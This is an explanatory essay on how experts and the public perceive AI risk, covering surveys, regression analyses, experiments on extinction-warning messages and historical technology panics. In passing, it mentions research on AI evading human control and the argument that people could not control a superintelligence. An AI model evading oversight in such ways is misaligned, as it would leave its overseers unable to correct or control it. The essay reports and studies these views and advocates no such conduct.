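Oddly, the public gave the scenario in which AI destroys humanity a milder average value rating (−43) than AI that makes political decisions (−50). Some respondents may have softened their answers because they didn't believe the scenario, and others may have been careless. The preprint's text describes the public as more negative than experts about this scenario, but in the printed ratings the experts are more negative.

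Results for single scenarios are rough, because only about 25 experts rated each one and their average could easily be off by more than 20 points. The experts were also a loosely defined group. Brauner and colleagues contacted about 450 researchers, partly through their own networks, and asked them to forward the invitation. Anyone with basic knowledge of AI and more than a year in the field could take part, and fewer than half of the final group called themselves experts or recognized authorities. Most of the group were men, and the group's median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public.

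### One scenario through two equations

Brauner and colleagues also asked how people combine risk and benefit into a verdict. They used regression, which finds the weights that best predict one rating from others. On the −100 to +100 scale, their results are

Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

An extra ten points of perceived risk lowered experts' overall judgment by about two points and the public's by nearly four. Benefit counted about three times as much as risk for experts and about twice as much for the public.

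Both groups gave almost the same risk rating to AI that "makes independent decisions that affect our lives", 50.0 for experts and 52.8 for the public. But experts rated its benefit at 19.4 and the public at −10.4. The equations predict

Experts: −10.1 − 0.195 × 50.0 + 0.623 × 19.4 = −7.8

Public: −3.6 − 0.361 × 52.8 + 0.703 × (−10.4) = −30.0

The actual value ratings were −5.6 and −28.7, so the equations predict well here. People who agree about the risk of a technology can still rate its value very differently.

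Nearly all of the 22-point difference comes from the benefit ratings, not from the public's heavier weight on risk. Putting the experts' two ratings into the public's equation gives −8.0, almost exactly the experts' own verdict. The experts give risk less weight, but they also start from a lower baseline, and here the two differences cancel out. The benefit ratings are also the main reason for the difference across the study as a whole. With the experts' average ratings, the public's equation would predict a value of about zero, slightly better than the experts' −4. Seeing more benefit would raise the public's predicted value by about 14 points, and seeing less risk by fewer than 6.

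The difference in weights also depends on the method. The equations above compare people by their average ratings. When Brauner and colleagues compared scenarios instead, the risk weights were nearly identical (−0.483 for experts and −0.504 for the public). It is safer to conclude that the groups disagree about what AI is good for than that experts care less about danger.

Members of the public who saw more risk in AI also tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among experts. The two judgments need not be linked, since a powerful technology can be both useful and dangerous. In 2000 Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues found in an experiment that telling people about a technology's benefits also lowered their estimate of its risks, though the information had not mentioned risk. They concluded that people often base both judgments on a general feeling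 about the technology. If so, many people's answers about AI's risks and benefits partly reflect the same feeling.

### Does knowledge calm people?

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman notes that many scholars think people misjudge dangers through ignorance and bias. Campaigners who warn about AI rely on the same idea when they assume that voters would care more about the danger if they understood it. Campaigners who defend nuclear power also rely on it, but they assume that voters would care less.

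Some evidence suggests that information calms people. The laypeople in *Rating the Risks* greatly overestimated the deaths a nuclear accident could cause, and correcting that mistake should reduce fear in anyone who believes the correction. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which people with more technical skill or knowledge of AI trusted it more or saw more benefit in it. It also cites a meta-analysis, or pooled analysis of earlier results, that linked familiarity with lower perceived risk for AI built for specific tasks. Knowledge may explain part of the 47-point difference in risk ratings for self-driving cars, since experts are more likely to have followed the cars' safety record.

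Other findings link greater knowledge or use of AI to greater concern. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. YouGov found in 2023 that frequent users of AI tools were more concerned than non-users about AI ending humanity. The experts' higher risk ratings for surveillance, biased systems and machine-written news also suggest that knowledge can alarm people, because someone who has seen how such a system fails can picture the harm.

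In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, an organization that studies how people reason, asked 403 Americans to read descriptions of 16 possible harms from AI and rate their concern about each. Travis M. reports in *What's scaring people about AI?* that self-reported knowledge of AI did not predict concern, and that the researchers found no sign of a sudden change in concern at the higher levels of knowledge. Only ten people called themselves experts, though, so the survey could not have shown how real specialists differ.

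Friedman's 2019 study is the most serious challenge to the idea that ignorance explains people's priorities. He asked 3,000 Americans to compare 100 life-threatening risks and found that they knew fairly well which ones killed more people, with a correlation of 0.82 between perceived and actual deaths. But what they wanted the government to do depended more on which victims they thought deserved protection and which problems they thought governments should be involved in. There is no comparable death count for AI, so people could be much less accurate about its risks.

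A correlation between knowledge and worry, positive or negative, cannot show whether knowledge calms people. Suppose that learning about AI changes nobody's level of worry, but calm people are more willing to study it. Of 100 worried people, 20 take a course, and of 100 calm people, 40 do. Among the 60 who took the course, 33% are worried, compared with 57% of the 140 who did not. The course would appear to have calmed people, but the difference would come entirely from who chose to take it.

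A frightening news story may also lead someone to read a lot about AI, which would make it look as if knowledge causes fear. If some people learn about AI because they are keen and others because they are afraid, the two effects may cancel out and leave no correlation between knowledge and fear, as in the Clearer Thinking survey. Self-reported knowledge is also hard to interpret because it partly measures confidence.

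Researchers could measure how knowledge affects worry by randomly assigning people to learn about AI, or by surveying computer science students in their first week and again at graduation. The result would probably depend on what people learned. A lesson on how rarely a medical program misreads a scan is unlikely to have the same effect on worry as a lesson on how criminals clone voices. Lack of knowledge may well explain some disagreements about particular uses of AI, but there is only weak evidence that it explains the overall gap between experts and the public.

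### Gains, trust and control

A simpler explanation, suggested by the benefit ratings, is that many people do not expect to gain much from AI. The German experts thought it fairly likely that AI would increase the wealth of many people (24) and create many jobs (16), while the public thought both unlikely (−18 and −31). In Pew's survey, too, experts were far more likely than the public to expect AI to benefit them personally. Someone who expects companies to profit and people like themselves to be laid off can reasonably take a darker view of AI than a researcher whose skills it makes more valuable.

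In the Clearer Thinking survey, however, 55% of respondents were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. Only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves than for society, and household income did not predict concern. This suggests that people are not thinking mainly of their own losses. They may still object to an unfair division of gains and losses, even if they don't expect to lose out themselves.

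Distrust of companies and governments could make people doubt any promised benefit and see any safeguard as weak. In 2000 Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found that people who trusted the authorities tended to perceive less risk, mainly from hazards they knew little about. People who cannot judge a danger themselves have to rely on how much they trust those in charge of it. Most people cannot judge the dangers of AI themselves, and few trust the leaders of AI companies.

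But distrust of companies cannot explain the whole gap. In Pew's survey, university experts had as little confidence in companies as the public did, yet they were about three times as likely to expect AI to benefit the country. Their optimism about AI evidently does not depend on trust in the firms that sell it. The causation could also run the other way, since people who dislike AI for other reasons may come to distrust the companies that promote it.

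Lack of control fits the psychometric results better than newness does, because control had one of the largest weights in the dread factor. Eileen Yam of Pew told Wiblin in 2025 that the public was apprehensive partly because it sensed that AI is fundamentally uncontrollable. In the German study, the public thought it fairly likely that humans would lose control of AI within ten years (18), while the experts thought it unlikely (−24). The public's unease about AI that flies aircraft or drives cars also fits this explanation, since a passenger cannot take over.

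The evidence on control is mixed. Experts and the public in Pew's survey were about equally likely to want more control over how AI is used in their lives. When Fox-Glassman and Weber adjusted for the other eight scales, people rated more controllable hazards as riskier, though results from nine overlapping scales and only 30 hazards are unstable. People also accept some large risks that they think they can control. Participants gave handguns the highest risk rating, 77, but considered that level of risk about acceptable. They rated motor vehicles lower, at 50, but those who had judged risk wanted them nearly eight times safer.

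### Values, politics, sex and income

People can reject a use of AI without thinking it dangerous. The German public gave AI that creates valuable works of art a low risk rating (−11), but an even lower benefit rating (−38) and a negative value rating (−16). Objections to an AI judge may be similar. A defendant may want to be heard by someone who understands what prison means, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

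Political values can also affect how people use information. In 2012 Dan Kahan and colleagues found that Americans with more scientific knowledge were more divided over climate change along cultural lines, though not more worried on average. The Clearer Thinking survey of October 2025 found little such division over AI. Political views did not predict overall concern, and conservatives were only slightly less concerned about inequality and discrimination. A year later YouGov found a difference between liberals and conservatives over extinction, which suggests that politics has since become more important.

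Sex is a better-established influence. In 1994 James Flynn, Slovic and C. K. Mertz found that white men in the United States judged many hazards less risky than other Americans did. The difference came mainly from about 30% of white men, who saw very little risk in anything and tended to be richer, better educated and more trusting of authorities. Richard Barke and colleagues later found that female scientists saw more risk in nuclear technology than male scientists did, so a scientific education does not remove the difference. In the German study, men made up 78% of the experts but 48% of the public, so, as in Pew's survey, some of the apparent effect of expertise is probably due to sex.

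Even together, these traits are poor predictors of how worried a person is. Clearer Thinking combined age, sex, education, income, class, political views, religiosity, spirituality, knowledge of AI and whether people lived in a city, and could explain only 8% of the variation in concern. Women and spiritual people were slightly more concerned, and nothing else had a noticeable effect. Knowing all these facts about a person would reduce the typical error in guessing their concern by only about 4%. Even the 8% is probably too high, because with about 400 people, a dozen predictors would explain about 3% of the variation by chance alone.

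The other 92% of the variation may partly reflect factors the survey did not test, such as trust, expected benefits or a sense of control. In its technical report, Clearer Thinking found one dominant factor across all 16 concerns, meaning that people who worried about one harm tended to worry about the others. Some of the variation may therefore come from temperament, or from a general feeling about AI like the one Finucane and colleagues described.

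### The experts' own stake

Experts have personal reasons to think well of AI. Their salaries, grants and reputations depend on it, and people rarely spend years on a technology they expect to do harm. An employer can matter even among people with similar training. In 1992 Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Slovic found that toxicologists who worked in industry saw less risk in chemicals than those at universities.

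It is hard to tell whether the job changes people's views or people choose jobs that suit their views. Researchers who become alarmed may leave, as Jacob Coxon did, which raises the average optimism of those who stay without making anyone more optimistic.

Self-interest doesn't explain some of the German results well. The researchers rated the risks of criminal misuse, surveillance and biased systems higher than the public did, which is unlikely if they wanted to protect their field. Researchers with that aim would also have little reason to tell surveyors that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction or something as bad. A stake in AI may make its benefits easier to see without hiding its dangers, which would fit the finding that researchers and the public differed more on benefits than on risks.

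### Everyday harms and extinction

For everyday uses of AI, such as deciding on loans, treatments and jobs, experts and the public disagree mostly about whether the technology will be useful. Expected gains, trust in the people in charge and the experts' own stake all directly affect that judgment. Knowledge should also help people make it, because these systems have track records that anyone can examine. A patient would have good reason to worry less if she learned that a diagnostic program was accurate, and more if she learned that it often failed for people like her.

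Extinction is different because almost nobody considers it useful. In the German study, both groups rated it as bad but differed widely on its likelihood, which the experts rated at −76 and the public at −20. An unfair division of losses can't explain that difference, since everyone would die, although people may still resent companies for taking that risk on their behalf. Lack of control fits best, because the usual argument for expecting extinction is that people could not control a superintelligence.

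Knowledge of present AI systems helps much less in judging the risk of extinction than in judging uses such as loans or medical scans, and specialists who know these systems well give estimates from 0% to 70%. Self-selection probably matters more, since groups that formed around existential risk give much higher figures than AI researchers in general. Trust also matters, but in a narrower sense than it does for loans or scans. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone may still feel fairly safe if they believe companies and governments would notice the danger and stop in time.

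## Experiments on how talk of extinction changes opinion

Critics often object that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fraud and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *The Washington Post* soon quoted critics who accused worried researchers of obsessing "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". The House of Lords said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers, including cyberattacks and disinformation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the Lords' warning and adds a complaint on behalf of poorer countries that rich countries are "minimizing future suffering while remaining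 ignorant of actual suffering".

These critics claim that talk of extinction may make individuals care less about fraud, that it may lead ministers and charities to spend their limited time and money on extinction instead of fraud, or both. A survey experiment can test the claim about individuals, but it can provide very little evidence about institutions.

### Hoes and Gilardi's test

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All were recruited through the survey site Prolific, and nobody took part twice.

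Participants in three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential threats from AI, another about its present harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that what the three groups read would differ only in content.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the February study, Hoes and Gilardi asked how capable AI was of causing each. They realized that this question mixed up probability and severity, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

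| Effect of reading extinction headlines on | Study | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
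| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests at the usual threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce about three false positives, which the corrected p-values allow for.

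The headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The rise of 0.28 is 7% of the five-point scale's range. Six of the seven results for immediate harm were also rises, though most were too small to distinguish from chance. Those ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms. Even participants who had just read about extinction considered immediate harms more pressing.

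The exception is the May result, in which people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. It narrowly missed significance after correction, and the June study did not reproduce it. Based on the June figures, the true effect on that question is roughly between −0.2 and +0.4, and a simple average of the two studies is a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale. Reading about extinction may therefore distract people from immediate harms, but only slightly.

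Hoes and Gilardi concluded that worries about alarmist coverage "may be exaggerated". Gilardi told the University of Zurich that the public debate should not be a choice between present and future problems. People who fear extinction welcomed the result. One of them, in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, pointed out that Hoes had announced the paper with a dismissive reference to "sci-fi doom", so any bias she had would have favored finding that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems.

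### What five headlines cannot show

By February 2024, AI and extinction had been in the news for a year, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had probably already seen many. If the 2023 coverage had changed how much people cared about bias or fraud, it would have changed the control group too, and comparing the groups would not have revealed the change.

Ratings also let participants express high concern about every danger, but their attention is limited. Someone with half an hour for the news may spend it on an article about superintelligence and never reach the one about a faulty program that cut off people's benefits, yet still rate both dangers highly when asked.

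The claim about institutions needs other evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses the argument that talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as leading politicians to write laws about future AI, and that these effects distract from real harms today. The paper finds both steps largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside the talk of extinction. This is good evidence against the view that present harms have dropped out of the debate, but weaker evidence against the view that attention to them would have grown faster without the warnings, since nobody can observe that alternative. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result for individuals but treats the effects on funding,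 expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

### Longer warnings

Articles may change opinion more than headlines do. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 Americans answer questions before and after reading excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic AI risk. One article warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

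Readers' view of AI's effect on society clearly worsened. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, meaning the data were that many times more probable if opinions had changed than if they had not. This measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change. Readers also lost confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37, but that result is less certain because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after, and the second set may have drawn more negative answers. The results were inconclusive on whether the articles changed readers' views about humans losing control of AI, the fear that extinction warnings usually rest on. The articles had little or no effect on whether people expected AI to replace workers, or on how much they blamed users and developers for harm.

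Hou and colleagues had set out mainly to study wording. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of chatbots or of the systems that recommend products and videos. Some versions described the systems in human terms, such as how models "think and make the decisions they do", and others referred to mechanisms and patterns. Across both technologies, the choice of terms made no detectable difference on any of 13 measures, and on 12 of them the evidence favored no effect, although critics have long argued that human terms mislead the public. The content of an article seems to matter more than its vocabulary, at least after one reading.

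### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at the Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares, one of the book's authors, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that models trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human values. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 129 answered the survey beforehand and 113 afterward. The researchers could match the before and after answers of 89 people.

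The audience's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but a median can move a whole band when only a few people change their answers. Most of the audience (61%) didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

| Had heard about the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
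|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing. Newcomers changed their opinions most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. The fall among self-described experts comes from just two people.

In a self-selected audience, support for treating extinction from AI as a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong support rose from 73% to 85%. Overall support had little room to rise because it started so high. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same sentence.

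The survey's main problem is that it had no control group, so it can't show how much of the change came from the arguments. An hour of thinking about any frightening subject might raise people's estimates. Some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, even though the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if those who were unimpressed tended to leave early, the matched group would look more persuaded than the audience was. Soares also had a stake in the result, as author, speaker and co-writer of the study. The organizers of a similar event could create a control group by randomly admitting half the applicants to the first talk and half to a repeat a week later, then surveying everyone after the first.

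Campaigners have also run smaller tests. *Effective AI Outreach*, an advocate's account of a pilot with 100 participants, reports that short explanations raised concern about AI and support for regulating it. The other studies found effects in the same direction, but this sample is too small to show much about how large the effect is.

### Concern without action

The largest randomized test of whether messages about AI lead people to act concerned jobs, not extinction. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), the economists Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read a statement by an invented politician who predicted that AI and automation would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement or a balanced one, and a control group read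 none. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they themselves would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition, however, and the other two reduced it by about three points each. The pessimistic statement also made little difference to how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs.

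Only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced mobilization potential. The bleak one neither raised nor lowered it, so the paper's subtitle, which says that politicizing AI "reduces mobilization potential", is too broad. Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences by country or political ideology.

About 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. The survey company had insisted on putting the petition link at the very end, which probably reduced the number of signatures. Even so, the gap is a reason to be cautious about any study that measures willingness to act by asking people what they would do.

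### The case against leading with extinction

Some campaigners who take the risk of extinction seriously think it is the wrong thing to talk about in public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argued that three years of prominent warnings had not produced a mass movement, and gave three psychological reasons why.

People avoid thinking about their own deaths, and when reminded of them, they tend to defend their existing beliefs and dismiss the message. They also underestimate exponential growth, so a story about AI improving itself ever faster seems unrealistic. And they engage most with things they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. The paper therefore recommends starting with jobs, children and relationships, and using the resulting pressure to win measures such as independent audits and testing before release,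 which might also guard against catastrophe. Environmental campaigners did something similar when they combined air quality, wildlife and energy into one cause.

Trippenbach and colleagues then tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes. Every participant answered 15 questions, each showing four messages, and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Each message therefore appeared about

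1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3,500 times.

Of the six themes, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages reliably but does not measure the effect of any of them. One theme would have come last even if all 18 had moved people deeply. The method also relies on people knowing what would move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a trial in which people said that gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them, but urgent ones worked better when the researchers tested messages on 350,000 people.

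The psychological argument also has gaps, some of which the paper admits. Nobody had tested the three mechanisms on messages about AI. The stories that most increased searches for "AI regulation" were about teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots, which is odd if reminders of death drive people away. The paper's explanation is that parents can easily imagine losing a child. That is plausible, but it means the problem with talk of extinction is that extinction seems remote, not that it involves death. The nuclear film *The Day After* (1983) also reached a large audience with a story of mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its viewers knew about Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities.

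A randomized trial from March 2026 supports their ranking more strongly. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder, environmental harm scored 100 on the lab's index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative, so a score of 14 may not mean that only 14% were willing to act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but the lab did not randomize anger, and angry participants may already have been more willing to act.

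The lab had explained the purpose of such tests in its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, which described a "mobilization gap" between widespread concern and very little participation. People may not act on the harm that frightens them most. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that in other research by the lab, autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

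Mentioning extinction might still persuade people if it comes later in a message. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious showed messages to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to record their reactions. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the most persuasive story began with present problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moved to the hack of Hugging Face, and then to future catastrophe. Focus groups are small and the firm did not randomize, so this order is promising but still needs to be tested in an experiment.

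No published experiment appears to have varied who delivers an extinction warning, or compared the effect of stating a 10% chance of extinction with that of stating a 1% chance. Campaigners nonetheless act as if the messenger matters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in the San Francisco area with a panel on how to talk to ordinary people about AI catastrophe. One panelist, Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer, thought there was now plenty of research on AI evading human control and that the field needed people to explain it.

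### The dispute after 2026

Events in early 2026 seemed to support the argument against extinction messages. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, marched through London in February with a new group called Pull the Plug. Transformer reports that about 300 people were there at the peak and that organizers counted 500 over the day. That was far more than the few dozen at a protest the summer before, but tiny for a London march, and many of the marchers were worried about data centers, art or jobs. The LessWrong post contrasts the march with a petition that stopped a data center in a small Pennsylvania town after more than 1,800 people signed it. The comparison is a little unfair because signing a petition takes much less time than marching.

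Legislators in two countries took up Jacob Coxon's September thread, which is harder to reconcile with that argument. Trippenbach and colleagues had accepted that a bold message could attract public attention, but expected most people to dismiss it. The legislators' response is evidence that talk of extinction can put AI on the political agenda.

Views and speeches are not yet evidence that talk of extinction can build a mass movement. They don't show that people joined or marched, and nobody seems to have published figures showing that campaign groups grew. Anger about data centers had also already made people more receptive to such talk, and the 2025 paper recommended roughly this sequence.

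Warnings of extinction may work better on legislators than on the public. The LessWrong post, though otherwise critical of the message, credits a three-person team at ControlAI with using it to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures. This may be because a member of parliament can sponsor a bill, while an ordinary voter may see nothing useful to do. None of the experiments recruited politicians, so this explanation is untested.

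### How long the effects last

Participants who read warnings about AI generally became more worried about it or more willing to regulate it, and no study found a reliable drop in concern about other harms. But most of the researchers measured these effects in the same session as the warnings. Hoes and Gilardi questioned people right after they read the headlines, Hou and colleagues right after they read the articles, and Kestin and Soares at the end of the evening.

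Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining difference between the groups in what they wanted politicians to do. Events in between, including an American presidential election and the collapse of the German government, limit what can be concluded from this, as does the smaller sample. With roughly 750 people in each group, the survey could easily have missed a difference of less than about five points, so the original 6.7-point effect had probably faded, but part of it may have survived. There seems to be no comparable follow-up for a message about extinction.

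## How earlier fears of new technology ran their course

Many skeptics expect the fear of AI seen in the polls and warnings of 2026 to pass, as earlier fears of technology did. Freethink's *Albert Einstein said automation caused the Great Depression. It didn’t* reproduces an old headline in which Einstein blamed machines for the Depression, and argues that the same faulty logic now feeds fears about AI.

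### The cycle of technology panics

The psychologist Amy Orben gives the most detailed account of this idea in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), which describes a cycle with four stages. In the first, people come to see a new technology as beyond their control and blame it for an existing problem, such as teenage violence. In the second, politicians win attention by sharing the worry but leave scientists to find the answer. In the third, the scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start again with the same basic questions others asked about the previous technology. Their results come too late to guide policy, and in the fourth stage people start worrying about a newer technology instead.

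Radio went through this cycle. Americans owned 1.5 million sets in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Parents eventually stopped worrying about radio because they had started to worry about comic books and television, not because anyone had shown radio to be harmless.

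Orben based her account on novels, radio, films, comics, television, video games and social media, all of which fill people's free time. The fears were mostly about children, and the adults who raised the alarm seldom thought they were in danger themselves. Worry about teenagers confiding in chatbots fits this pattern well, but fear of extinction does not, because people who fear extinction expect to die too.

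Orben also did not conclude that the fears were baseless, so her paper is weak support for ignoring a warning. She complained that research is too slow, and noted that by the time anyone can prove harm, a technology may be too deeply embedded in daily life to control. Policy on new technology may therefore always have to be a gamble.

### Five alarms compared

Technologies that people once thought could wreck the economy or kill millions make a better comparison with AI than comic books do.

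| | Feared outcome | Did specialists raise the alarm? | Public opinion | Response | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons and power | World war, reactor disasters | Yes, including physicists who built the bomb | 64% named nuclear war the most urgent problem in 1959, 16% in 1964 | Test ban, arms treaties, reactor rules | No nuclear war since 1945, but several serious accidents |
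| Automation, 1950s–60s | Mass unemployment | Some did, others disagreed | 8% felt threatened at work in 1965 | A presidential commission, tax cuts | Employment grew, but less-skilled men later lost ground |
| Year 2000 bug | Failure of banks, power and transport | Yes, programmers | 34% expected major problems in December 1998, 12% in November 1999 | Repairs worldwide | Mostly minor failures |
| Recombinant DNA | New diseases from laboratories | Yes, the researchers themselves | Few early polls | A pause, then safety rules | No known outbreak |
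| "Grey goo" | Tiny self-copying machines consume all life | A few did, others called it impossible | Most people had not heard of nanotechnology | Expert reviews | Nobody built such machines |

All five fears faded, at least for a time, but for different reasons.

### When attention moved on

The American figures on nuclear war in the table come from the historian Paul Boyer. The United States more than doubled its stock of warheads between 1959 and 1964, while the public was losing interest. Boyer attributed the loss of interest partly to the Vietnam War and to a 1963 treaty that moved most nuclear tests underground, out of public view. The question measured how much nuclear war was on people's minds, so many might still have said they were just as frightened if asked directly. Fear returned in the early 1980s and faded again as the Cold War ended. This time the danger also shrank, as governments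 cut the world's stock from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 today.

Fear of nuclear power followed accidents more closely. In Harris polls, 63% of Americans favored building more reactors in 1975, but support and opposition were about equal soon after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In Gallup polls, the share who favored nuclear energy rose from 44% in 2016 to 61% in 2025. The accident record hardly changed in those years, so concern about energy supplies and the climate probably explains more of the recovery than new evidence about safety does.

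Alarm about machines taking jobs has come and gone repeatedly. In February 1928 *The New York Times* announced that the "march of the machine" was leaving workers idle, though unemployment was only 4.2%, according to History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History*. The Depression made this argument far more persuasive, and full employment during the Second World War ended it.

In the 1950s the new word "automation" helped to revive the fear. Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of U.S. Steel, described a poll of more than a thousand factory workers in a speech printed as FEE's *More Machines Mean More Jobs* (1955). The workers favored "new and improved machines" by about three to one, but opposed more "automation" by three to two. Fairless said the two were identical and that the word alone had frightened people. He had an interest in saying so, and the workers may reasonably have understood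 "automation" to mean machines that replaced them. He also said that the number of telephone operators had grown by 79% in the 1940s despite the dial telephone, but automatic switching later eliminated nearly all of those jobs.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who helped found the theory of self-regulating machines, warned in 1950 of unemployment that would make the Depression "seem a pleasant joke". *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020), published in The American Interest, recounts that 35 intellectuals, activists and technologists told President Johnson in 1964 that a revolution in computing and automation was already putting people out of work. Yet only 8% of Americans told Harris pollsters in 1965 that they felt threatened by automation at work, according to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*.

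In 1966, President Johnson's National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress rejected the idea that the economy was about to be transformed. Unemployment had by then fallen from 5.4% to about 4%, which the commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy*, attributes to tax cuts and other fiscal policies. The commission surveyed 36 large industries and found that 16 were unlikely to see any automation in the next ten years. The press and politicians turned to Vietnam and civil rights, and the debate stopped almost at once.

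*Automation Anxiety* (Akst, 2013) reports that the median earnings of American men aged 25 to 64 later fell by 28% after inflation, between 1969 and 2009, and by 66% for those who had not finished high school. Trade and increased competition for jobs contributed to the decline along with technology, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects. Still, the commission had warned that unskilled workers might be stranded, and had proposed a guaranteed minimum income and public jobs for people who could not find work. Congress never adopted either in full. Politicians were blaming Japan by the time factory jobs were disappearing in large numbers.

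Ordinary people may never have stopped worrying. In a 1982 poll cited by Bowman and O'Neil, 68% said they would resist more automation at work, and 54% thought robots and automated procedures would reduce employment in the long run. The National Science Foundation asked Americans eight times between 1983 and 2003 whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated. According to GovAI's *Trend across time*, about as many disagreed in 2018, when researchers asked about "automation and AI", as in the earlier surveys. The share who agreed had fallen by 12 percentage points since 2003, but the share who didn't know had risen by 18, perhaps because the new survey was online and the old ones were by telephone.

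The economist Robert Shiller compares such fears to epidemics in *Narratives about Technology-Induced Job Degradation Then and Now* (2019). In his account, a story spreads as long as people pass it on faster than they forget it, then fades, and may return later in a changed form. This would explain why alarm over automation ended so suddenly in the 1960s even though the machines had not changed. It also means that a story's rise or fall is not evidence about the danger.

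### When precautions worked

To save memory, many programmers had stored years as two digits, so computers might read 2000 as 1900. In Gallup (1999), the share of Americans who expected this Year 2000 (Y2K) bug to cause major problems fell from 34% in December 1998 to 21% in March and 11% in August, and was 12% in November. Over the same period, the share who had heard a great deal about it rose from 39% to 70%. People calmed down as they learned more, or at least as they heard that repairs were under way. Gallup (1999) found that summer that most people were confident in the preparations of government and large companies.

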